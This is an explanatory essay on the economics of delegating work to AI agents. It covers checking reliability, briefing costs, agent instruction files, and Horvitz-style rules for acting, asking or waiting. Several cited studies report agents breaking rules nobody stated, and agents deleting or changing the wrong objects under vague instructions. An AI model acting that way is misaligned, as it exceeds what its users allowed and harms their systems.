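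For a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a cost of 1 for working by hand, doing the task by hand yields 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5. Delegating without checking avoids that cost but leads to more failures, and yields 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so this worker should not delegate without checking. Delegating with checks yields more than 3.5 only if checking reliability is above about 0.35, out of a maximum of 1 in this example.

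### Why the best choice jumps

In the model, a worker whose checking slowly improves delegates nothing until reliability reaches the threshold, and then delegates everything. For any given amount of checking, the payoff changes linearly with *d*, the share of work delegated, so the best *d* is 1 if delegating is worth even slightly more than working by hand and 0 if it is worth slightly less.

Checking effort can jump along with it. At an efficiency of 0.8, a worker with a reliability just below 0.35 has no AI output to check, so checking effort is zero. Just above 0.35, the formulas give a best effort of about 0.75, most of the way to the maximum.

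Workers who are poor at checking do best to delegate without checks if they are slow by hand, and to keep the task if they are fast. Everyone else does best to delegate and check. The step from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual than the others. At an efficiency of 0.7, checking becomes worthwhile at a reliability of about 0.16, and the best checking effort rises smoothly from zero. Effort also jumps at this step if a brief check finds almost nothing, as when a reviewer has to understand a whole program before she can spot any mistake.

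It is less clear how abruptly real behaviour would change. When Huang and colleagues added a small penalty that grows with the square of *d*, a zone of partial delegation appeared between the extremes. When they let tasks vary in difficulty, the boundaries became smoother, because the same worker chose differently for easy and hard tasks. Someone who delegates a mix of tasks may therefore change her habits gradually, even if each decision is all or nothing.

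Lijo did observe a sudden switch, but in AI reviewers rather than people. The reviewers checked figures in AI-written financial briefs, and their instructions set a price for each look-up and each missed error. At those prices, checking every figure was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the rate was 2%, three in four reviewers checked nothing, and when told it was 10% or higher, all of them checked everything. The reviewers had been given the costs they needed for this calculation, which people seldom have.

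### The worker's break-even point and the employer's

An employer may value the same outcomes differently from the worker. In the default example, success is worth 14 to the employer and failure is worth −12, but the employer bears only 30% of the worker's effort. The table shows what the worker and the employer each get when the worker does the task by hand or delegates it without checking.

| Execution efficiency | Worker's choice | Worker gets | Institution gets |
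|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | By hand | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | Unchecked delegation | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | By hand | 3.0 | 7.05 |
| 0.7 | Unchecked delegation | 3.1 | 4.9 |

At an efficiency of 0.7, a careful worker who judges the AI accurately but has no checking ability gains 0.1 by delegating. Delegating saves 1.5 in effort, and the worker counts the additional failures as a loss of 1.4. The institution's result falls from 7.05 to 4.9.

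Delegating without checking benefits the worker once doing the task by hand costs more than 1.4, but it would benefit the institution only if that cost exceeded about 8.7. The slowest worker in the example has a cost of 5, so with these numbers the institution would never want anyone to delegate without checking.

A better AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and no checking ability now gets 3.8 from delegating and stops working by hand. The institution's result falls from 7.2 to 6.2 because the improved AI still fails more often than the worker did. If the success rate stays at 65% and the worker only believes it has risen, the institution's result falls to 4.9.

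Slightly better checking can have a similar effect when it makes delegation worthwhile for the worker but is still too weak to protect the institution. A worker with an efficiency of 0.8 who just passes the reliability threshold of 0.35 starts to delegate, and the institution's result drops from 7.2 to about 7.0. With a reliability of 1, both gain clearly, and the worker reaches about 4.3 and the institution about 8.8.

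Wharton's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology — It’s Psychology* describes related research in which people have less incentive to check an agent's output carefully as it becomes more accurate, while vigilance becomes more costly. This fits the model fairly well, because each check is less likely to find an error when errors are rare, but the employer still bears most of the loss from an error that a check would have caught.

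Employers do not always want more checking, though. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling quickly while the cost of verifying it rises, because feedback is slow and experts are scarce. This creates economic pressure to deploy agents unchecked and let hidden risks build up. Employers may then be as tempted as workers to skip checking, and the losses may fall on customers who had no say in the decision.

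An employer that can observe workers checking an agent's output could pay them to do it. Huang and colleagues found that a small reward for checking effort widened the range of workers who check and narrowed the range in which the institution loses. A tight limit on time or attention had the opposite effect. Some people could no longer do the task by hand, and they delegated without checking because careful checks also took too long. A manager who gives workers agents and shortens every deadline may get this result.

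The example also leaves out the cost of briefing. If *C<sub>a</sub>* included a briefing cost of 0.2, the worker's payoff from unchecked delegation at an efficiency of 0.7 would fall from 3.1 to 2.9. The worker would then do the task by hand for a payoff of 3.0, and the institution would keep its 7.05. Making an agent easier to instruct removes a cost for the worker, but that cost may have been why workers did some tasks by hand.

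### An illustration from radiology

Huang and colleagues illustrate how one might estimate the quantities in their model from records of clinicians who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. They do not present this as a test of the model. The example covers one clinician and 38 cases, and a case counts as a success only if the reading matches the expert labels on all 14 possible findings. The clinician alone succeeded in 44.7% of cases, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%.

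From these figures they infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. This corresponds to a checking reliability of about 0.11, which under the model means the clinician should work by hand. For a higher quality target, chosen as an example, they calculate that the hospital could raise the clinician's checking reliability to 0.335, raise execution efficiency from 0.342 to 0.479, or find an AI that succeeds 43.2% of the time.

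These estimates are very fragile. In a sample of 38, the AI's 36.8% is 14 cases and the joint 39.5% is 15, so the detection rate depends on one additional success. The times are also heavily adjusted. The clinician took longer per case with the AI than without it, but Huang and colleagues attribute some of the extra time to data entry and subtract an estimate of it, which brings the assisted time to 116.8, against 172.5 for working alone. They also exclude the few cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI reading, because in their model checking never causes a mistake.

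Even a larger sample would reveal little about the choice to delegate, because clinicians did not choose when to see the AI's predictions. To test this choice, researchers would need to let clinicians decide when to see the predictions, measure how well each one checks them, and see whether their choices change near the predicted thresholds.

### What the model leaves out

Huang and colleagues study one worker and one task at a time, and they treat the reliability of checking as given, but it changes with experience. A developer who has reviewed fifty of an agent's changes knows where it tends to go wrong, so checking the next one takes less effort. But she may also lose some of her ability to judge the code if she no longer writes any. Delegating a task that would take slightly less effort to do herself could therefore make her better or worse at checking later work, and a model of a single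 task cannot show which.

Briefing and checking may also have benefits that the model and the inequality leave out. One reader of One Useful Thing's essay objected in a comment that it treats repeated rounds of delegation as mere inefficiency, when explaining an idea often leads people to rethink it. If the developer realizes while writing her instructions that the invoices should have used the new date format, some of her briefing time was work on the task itself.

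Neither calculation includes enjoyment. A programmer who likes solving a kind of problem may reasonably keep it even if an agent would save her half an hour, and someone who hates filling in expense claims may reasonably delegate them even if that takes five minutes longer.

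## The cost of explaining the task

The hard part of briefing an agent is working out what it needs to know. Typing the brief is usually quick, but the user often can't tell whether she has told the agent enough until she sees the result. The examples so far left out this difficulty, because they used a fixed briefing time of 5 or 6 minutes, as though the user already knew what to write.

### Why briefings leave things out

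Some of what a user wants is tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's word for knowledge that people rely on but cannot fully put into words. An editor may see at once that a paragraph is wrong for her magazine and still struggle to say why.

Users also leave out details that would be easy to state, because they don't think of them. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a study in which 12 people tried a web agent built at Microsoft. For one of them, the agent looked up ticket prices at the Seattle Aquarium, assuming that the user did not live in Washington state. A few words about where the user lived would have prevented this, but only if the user had realised that it mattered.

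Some requirements don't exist yet when the user writes the briefing. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people work with an agent in Excel. When the agent started editing straight away, 35% of the new requirements people expressed came up only after they had seen its edits. Even a careful first message would have missed some of these.

The user also has to predict what the agent will misread. "Delete the old branch" is clear to someone with one old branch in mind, but the agent may find four. Each precaution against a misreading takes a few words. Most will be unnecessary, but the user can't know in advance which ones.

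### When explaining amounts to doing the work

A user can ask an agent to rename 300 files in one sentence, but fully briefing it to answer an angry client of ten years would nearly amount to writing the reply. She can write a shorter briefing if she is willing to accept a generic reply.

Most programming tasks lie somewhere between these two. For *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) assembled 138 real changes to Python projects. The average change edited 119 lines, and the average task description had 212 words. Typing that description would take about five minutes at 40 words a minute, but working out what to write may take longer. Many of the original requests were too vague to test, so the researchers had an AI agent write fuller descriptions with access to the finished change, which a user writing a briefing would not have.

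### What a gap in the briefing does

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of a briefing matters. They wrote complete specifications for 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or reporting on access logs. They made six worse versions of each, in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on the agent's actions were either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs.

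| Briefing | Finished the task | Finished it within the constraints | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

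If the goal is missing, the run usually fails, and the user will probably notice. A missing constraint is harder to spot. Without it, the agents finished as often as with a complete briefing, but every finished run broke a rule that nobody had told them about. This result is partly due to the experiment's design, since the tasks came with tools that tempted agents to break the rules, and nobody answered the agents' questions. Still, the developer who forgot to mention the invoices was in much the same position. Huang, Li and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may access, then the result they want, then the inputs, because agents rarely ask about unclear constraints.

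A vague target can do as much damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 routine jobs, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. The agents worked without approval prompts. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong object or went further than intended. Most of the wordings were deliberately vague, so these figures don't estimate everyday error rates. Phrases that fit several objects, such as "the old one", were the main source of actions on the wrong target. Typing the exact name takes a few seconds. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared or live system hardly made the agents more reluctant to act, so a user can't count on an agent to infer that it should be careful.

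Farrag reviewed 67 sources and concludes that dependable AI-assisted software is limited by how rigorously people specify it, not by the models' capability. The large drops in the table support the point about specification. Ruling out model capability looks too strong, because nearly a quarter of the runs with a complete briefing also failed, although a five-minute time limit may account for some of those failures.

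### Who briefs well

If the difficulty is knowing what to ask for, people who know the subject should get more out of an agent than people who only know how to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the largest body of evidence on this, covering about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

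An AI classifier read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users therefore seem to mostly explain what they want and leave the agent to work out how to do it.

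Another classifier rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. A session counted as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and users in the same broad type of occupation. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice's. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices ended with a failure and no code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else.

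A background in programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%.

The classifiers judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Their signals of expertise included how precisely the user framed directions and whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A smooth session may therefore make its user look more expert than she is. The study provides fairly good evidence that precise directions and success go together, but weaker evidence that knowledge of the subject causes both. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone later used the code.

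An experienced programmer can describe a familiar change to an agent in two lines, but delegating saves her little time because she could make the change quickly herself. A novice could save much more time but can't explain what she wants. The accountant is better placed to delegate than either, because she knows exactly what the script must do and might need a week to write it. Her difficulty is checking the finished code, which she can't read.

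### Agreeing on a plan first

In co-planning, the user and the agent edit a plan before the work starts. The user can correct a proposed plan instead of writing one from scratch, and a step in it may remind her of a requirement she would have left out. Participants in the *Magentic-UI* study often edited the plan to add personal preferences.

It is less clear that co-planning saves time. Each of the 24 people in the spreadsheet experiment did one task with an agent that began work immediately and another with an agent that first asked questions and proposed a short plan. They took an average of 10.4 minutes with the plan and 8.8 without it. They needed fewer rounds of correction with the plan, 1.4 instead of 2.2, but the finished spreadsheets were similar, and almost everyone was satisfied with both. Planning therefore shifted some of the effort from correcting the agent to briefing it, without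 reducing the total. The tasks were small, and a wrong start wasted only a minute or two. A plan should be much easier to justify when a wrong start would waste three hours, but the experiment did not test that.

Most participants preferred the planning version anyway. Fourteen said they liked being able to edit the plan's steps, but only two edited them in the plan itself. The nine who stated the most requirements at the start tended to enjoy the other version more. One participant said of planning with an AI, "I might as well just do that myself".

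*Cocoa* (2024) reports a similar result for harder work. Its system puts the agent's plan in the researcher's own project document, where the researcher and agent can take turns editing and carrying out the steps. Sixteen researchers used it on open questions from their own projects, and also used an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3, but no more useful. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session inspecting output, compared with 54% in the chat, but a larger share editing it. Planning, editing and inspecting together took about 70% of the session with Cocoa and 75% with the chat, so the total fell only slightly.

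More elaborate tools for editing plans may not help either. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people were given faulty plans to repair. They produced slightly worse plans with extra tools, such as automatic merging of steps, than with the basic ones. In 169 of their 178 written messages, they told the planner what to change, and they described what was wrong in only a few. This meant they were diagnosing the faults themselves, which takes effort. As they tired, they also began to accept plausible results without checking them.

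The most impressive figure for human input comes from *Magentic-UI*, which had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. When this simulated user had a person's written plan for solving each question, the agent's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. Not all of this gain came from better planning, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent gave none. The simulated user was also given its plans, while a real user would first have to work out how to solve each problem, which is a good part of the job.

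### Writing the briefing once

A user can write down recurring instructions once instead of repeating them for every task. Coding agents read standing instruction files, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of each session. These files typically explain how to run the tests, where things are and which conventions to follow. In the projects that Gloaguen and colleagues used, the files averaged 641 words, about three times the length of a task description. Some agents also keep notes from earlier work in a memory. Users can also write a template, which is a briefing with blanks for the details that change. Magentic-UI combines memory and templates by turning a completed task into a saved plan, which the user can attach to a similar request later.

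Whether an instruction file is worth writing depends mainly on how often the task recurs. The 20-minute task from the previous section broke even with 5 minutes of briefing. Suppose the user spends 60 minutes on an instruction file that cuts each briefing to 2 minutes.

| | 5 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the file per task | 12 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Briefing saved per task | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
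| Total gain or loss | 45 minutes lost | 90 minutes gained |

Writing the file takes as much work as it saves over 20 tasks. If she expects only five, she would do better to brief the agent on each one separately or do them by hand, but if she expects 50, she should write the file and delegate.

This calculation assumes that the file saves her typing but does not make the agent succeed more often. If it also raised the success rate from 70% to 80%, each delegation would save another 2 minutes of manual work, and 12 tasks would be enough. Experiments give little reason to expect such an improvement. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents and found that developer-written files raised success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance. AI-generated files lowered it slightly, and both kinds increased the cost of running the agent by roughly a fifth.

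*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared 288 runs of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without the project's instruction file and 55.6% with it, while Codex passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The near-misses Khatri examined came from weak engineering rather than missing facts about the project, which is further evidence against Farrag's view. But the experiment was small and, by Khatri's estimate, had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

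Neither experiment recorded how long it took a person to brief the agent, and both scored success by whether tests passed. An instruction such as "never change the date format on invoices" could therefore save a user a lot of repetition without affecting results like these. In Khatri's sample, one project's warning that its full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes may have saved time. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. This result is only suggestive because it comes from five tasks, but it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' advice to include only what the agent would not find in the project's existing documentation.

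### Keeping the instructions current

An instruction file also needs upkeep. If the 50 tasks are spread over a year and the user spends 5 minutes a month updating the file, her gain falls from 90 minutes to 30. At 10 minutes a month, she loses 30 minutes.

Many developers seem not to maintain their instruction files. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, collected 3,387 files from 1,000 software projects. Of the files whose history they analysed, 40.4% had only one recorded modification. Such a file may still be accurate, but *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check that found outdated references in 23.0% of 356 projects. Projects that keep separate files for different agents have to update each one. Shanto and colleagues found divergent guidance in 16.1% of the 386 pairs of matching sections they compared.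 In Dawarich, a location-tracking application, one file specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, and the other requires Biome.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of three real outdated lines from instruction files. Two models worked on 22 repair tasks with each line left as it was, corrected or deleted, for a total of 732 runs. The agents followed an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs. For one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, this added about two tool calls per run, a third more than with the correct command. The other two lines added no measurable work, and the agents fixed nearly all the bugs regardless.

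More worryingly, in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, its first check of the repair ran no tests, often while the system reported that the command had succeeded. The agents worked around the problem each time, but none corrected the file, so the next session would encounter the same command. Mehtiyev and colleagues compare this to a debt with interest due every session, although a one-line edit would fix the file.

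Outdated instructions sometimes cause errors in an agent's work. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that an old document about combat rules led an agent to calculate damage through a part of the program the developers had replaced. The code looked correct, the error appeared only in testing, and someone had to trace it by hand.

A user can limit both the writing and the upkeep by starting with a nearly empty file. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Anthropic's documentation recommends updating the file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time or the user has to repeat a correction. It also recommends reviewing the file periodically to remove outdated or conflicting rules, because the agent may choose arbitrarily between two rules that conflict. This way, the user spends the hour a few minutes at a time and doesn't have to guess at the outset whether there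 will be 5 such tasks or 50.

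## When the agent should act, ask or do nothing

No briefing, however long, settles everything an agent will come across. When something is unsettled, the agent can guess and carry on, ask the user, or leave that part alone. A wrong guess causes repair work, a question takes up the user's attention, and the user has to do whatever the agent leaves alone.

In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed a rule for when an agent should act, ask or do nothing. Software makers had reason to want one after Microsoft released Clippy, an animated assistant, in 1996. Most users found Clippy an inconvenience because it offered help when they didn't need any, according to *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

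### The LookOut calendar assistant

Horvitz tried out these ideas at Microsoft in LookOut, a prototype that ran on top of the e-mail and calendar program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

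If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If the probability was moderate, LookOut asked whether she wanted help. If the probability was high, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit and save. It could interpret phrases such as "later in the week", and it counted "tomorrow" from the day the sender wrote the message.

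Without LookOut, the user had to open the calendar, find the day and type in the time and subject. That takes perhaps half a minute, so a few needless interruptions could easily use up all the time LookOut saved.

### The threshold for acting

Either the user has the goal, here scheduling something, or she doesn't, and the software either acts or does nothing. This gives four outcomes. Horvitz assigned each a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. In the notation below, *A* means that the software acts, *G* that the user has the goal, and ¬ means "not". If *p* is the probability that she has the goal, given the evidence in the message, the expected utilities are

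$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{nothing}) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

The software should act if the first is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold probability:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The numerator is what the user loses if the software acts when she didn't want it to. The second bracket in the denominator is what she loses if it does nothing when she wanted it to act. The larger the first loss is compared with the second, the surer the software has to be that she wants the action before it acts.

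The utilities in this table are invented for illustration. The last row will be needed shortly.

| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 |

If the user wants an appointment and the agent does nothing, the outcome still has a value of 0.4, because she can make the appointment by hand. Acting when she doesn't want one loses 1, and doing nothing when she does loses 0.6. Acting is therefore better than doing nothing when the probability that she wants an appointment is above 1 / (1 + 0.6), or about 0.63.

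The threshold depends on the user's situation. It rises when she is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window is more annoying then. It falls when she is in a hurry, because she loses more if the software fails to help. A bigger screen also lowers it, because the window is less likely to cover what she is reading.

### Asking as a third option

Asking adds two utilities, *u*(*D*,*G*) and *u*(*D*,¬*G*), where *D* stands for dialog. If the user has the goal, a question is usually a little worse than simply acting, because she has to answer it first. If she doesn't, a question is usually much better than an unwanted action. The expected utility of asking is therefore

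$$EU(\text{ask}) = p\,u(D,G) + (1-p)\,u(D,\neg G)$$

With three options there are two thresholds. The software should start asking when *EU*(ask) overtakes *EU*(nothing), and stop asking and simply act when *EU*(act) overtakes *EU*(ask). With the values in the table, the three expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{act}) = p \qquad EU(\text{nothing}) = 1-0.6p \qquad EU(\text{ask}) = 0.8+0.05p$$

Asking is worth more than doing nothing when 0.8 + 0.05*p* exceeds 1 − 0.6*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.2 / 0.65, or about 0.31. Acting is worth more than asking when *p* exceeds 0.8 + 0.05*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.84. The software should therefore ask when *p* is between about 0.31 and 0.84. At *p* = 0.5, for example, asking is worth 0.825, doing nothing 0.7 and acting 0.5.

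If the user is busy with other work, and a question is therefore worth 0.1 less to her whether or not she has the goal, the band in which asking is best shrinks to between about 0.46 and 0.74. If a question is worth about 0.21 less instead, asking is never worthwhile. In the original table, a question was worth 0.15 or 0.2 less than the best outcome, so the band disappears when the loss from an interruption a little more than doubles. People's availability can easily vary that much in a day, so software that can't detect the change will ask at bad moments.

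LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly.

### Making interruptions and mistakes cheaper

Horvitz's paper lists twelve principles, several of which aim to limit the work that software creates for its user. Monadjemi and colleagues note that following these principles became one way to define a mixed-initiative interface.

The first principle is that automation should give the user more value than direct manipulation would, which is another form of the break-even test. Another is that the system should consider the user's attention when choosing when to offer help. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they turned to the calendar. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut waited a few seconds before making its offer and based the delay on the length of the text.

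Users should also be able to start and stop the service easily. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud, and the user could dismiss it by saying "go away" or closing the message. If she ignored it, it apologised and disappeared.

Horvitz also recommended limiting the harm from wrong guesses. If the user can close an unwanted appointment with one click, the utility of an unwanted appointment might be 0.5 instead of 0. The software should then act without asking once the probability that the user wants the appointment reaches about 0.67, instead of 0.84. If the utility is about 0.73 or higher, asking is never the best choice. A good undo function can therefore replace many questions. Coding agents that save a copy of each file before editing it have this advantage for files, but not for remote databases.

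Lastly, when the software is uncertain, it should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not find an exact time in a message, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure which of four old branches to delete could list them without deleting any.

These principles are sensible, but the paper gives no figures on whether LookOut saved its users any time.

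### From one choice to hundreds

LookOut made one small decision per message, whereas an AI agent may make hundreds in a single task. The same comparison applies to each decision, but an agent that is 99% sure of each of 200 independent choices has only a 13% chance of getting them all right. Asking about all 200 would take more time than most tasks justify, so the agent has to ask only about the few that matter.

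An agent needs reliable probabilities to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. These are harder to get than they were for LookOut, which had a single yes-or-no question and hundreds of labelled examples of each answer. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), a test of coding agents, found that language models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones, and an agent that can't do this has little basis for deciding when to ask.

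Better calibration would not solve the whole problem. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent's confidence can be well calibrated for the task as described even when the description leaves out something important. In the earlier date example, the agent might have been 99% sure which date format the developer wanted, and right. The invoices would still have gone wrong, because the agent never considered whether to change them. Kaur and colleagues think mixed-initiative systems in general share this limit, since they regulate who acts within a task but rarely check whether the task's description is complete.

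Harms also vary far more for an agent than they did for LookOut. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed confidence thresholds because developers must tune them for each task and because many of them ignore what is at stake. If a wrong action in the example has a utility of −9 instead of 0, for instance because it deletes customer records, the agent should ask unless it is about 98.5% sure. Horvitz's equations allow for such differences, so the problem is using one threshold for everything. But somebody still has to tell the agent how much worse it is to delete records than to open an unwanted window.

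Finally, LookOut asked about a message the user was already reading. The user of an AI agent has often turned to something else by the time a question arrives, or may be running several agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who answers questions about several tasks. The total cost has four parts:

- a delay cost for every period in which a task is unfinished, which is higher for urgent tasks
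- the computing cost of each search the agent makes by itself
- an interruption cost for each question it submits
- the person's time for each answer

An agent that withdraws its question before the person gets to it saves them the time of answering, but it has already interrupted them. Because the agents all need the same person's attention, a trivial question from one may also delay an urgent question from another.

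### Estimating what an answer is worth

Recent methods estimate the value of a question from how the answer would change what the agent does. If the agent would take the same action whatever the user said, the question has no value, no matter how uncertain the agent is. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that works this way. The assistant lists several things the user might mean, simulates how she would answer a possible question if she meant each one, and estimates how much the answer would improve its action. It asks only if the value of asking, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is higher than the value of acting immediately.

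The assistant was tested on simulated household tasks, such as preparing an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk and the order of serving. When it had seen examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of that person's preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without those examples, it satisfied about half, roughly the same as an agent that always asked, but with about an eleventh as many questions.

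In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, users could correct wrong answers, so the assistant asked fewer questions and relied on corrections. This is consistent with Horvitz's advice about mistakes that do little harm. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt this way. The more reasoning effort they used, the fewer clarifications they asked for, apparently because they used it to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they had understood the request.

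The method looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question may be useful mainly because its answer makes a better second question possible. The answer to "Is this for customers or for the accounts department?" may not settle anything about a report, but it helps the agent choose its next question.

### Whether asking improves the work

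The strongest case for asking comes from software written from scratch. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The opening requests were incomplete, and another AI system answered questions as the client. The table shows how often two inexpensive models delivered software that passed every acceptance test.

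| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

If a working program is worth the $4,000 the client paid for it, the improvement from 6% to 49% is worth about $1,700. The client could spend many hours answering questions before that time cost more than the gain. The true gain is probably smaller, because the tests expected particular inputs and outputs that an agent was unlikely to guess without asking. The table also suggests that the agents' questions were incomplete, since across the nine models in the main comparison, agents had on average uncovered only about a third to a half of the hidden requirements when they stopped.

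A test of agents that operate websites was much less encouraging. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users of different ages and backgrounds reworded 74 tasks. Averaged over nine models, the share of requirements met fell from 69% with the original instructions to 44% with the reworded ones. When the researchers made one model, GPT-6 Astra, ask at least one question before acting, its score on the reworded tasks did not improve, going from 43.4% to 42.1%.

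One reason is that the agents asked about the wrong things. Only 24% of their 609 questions in the main experiment concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another is that missing information often wasn't the problem. In 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent had worked on what the user asked for and still got something wrong. In tasks such as ordering food or sending an e-mail, asking even lowered the score from 58% to 47% when the agent had the original instructions. This drop is partly an artefact, because the simulated users answered with new wishes that were not in the instructions used for scoring.

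These results are compatible. The Upwork tasks withheld information the agent needed, and its instructions were to find out critical details. Making an agent ask a question when it already has the information only adds an interruption.

### How many questions are enough

Agents can often ask fewer questions without doing much worse. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested eight models as customer-service and shopping agents with simulated users. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. With limits of one to three questions, the burden on the user fell by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward, the benchmark's score for the finished task.

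Zhang and colleagues counted each question as one unit of burden, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. Asking a shopper to confirm the only order they have is avoidable, but proposing a replacement isn't if only the shopper can approve it. When human judges compared two conversations with the same number of questions and found one more effortful, they chose the one with the higher calculated burden 75% of the time.

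On scales from 0 to 100, the limits lowered the average reward from 49.4 to 44.7 and the burden from 29.5 to 13.7. A user gains from a limit if she would give up about 0.3 points of reward to avoid one point of burden. Few people could say whether they would, and the answer surely differs between buying socks and booking a flight. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden only to 24.9.

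The models differed more in what they asked than these averages show. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained over twice as much reward per unit of burden as any other model. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the burden by another 13%, with little loss of reward.

Users may also value being asked for its own sake. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) treats a clarifying question as generally supporting the user's control when a request lacks crucial information, even though the model could guess. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people were more satisfied with an agent that involved them only when needed than with one they had to monitor continually. In interviews for *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), 30 participants did not find an assistant's unprompted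 help disruptive, although wordy replies frustrated seven of them.

### Asking early

Asking the same question later in a task is usually less useful, because the agent may already have built on a wrong guess. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

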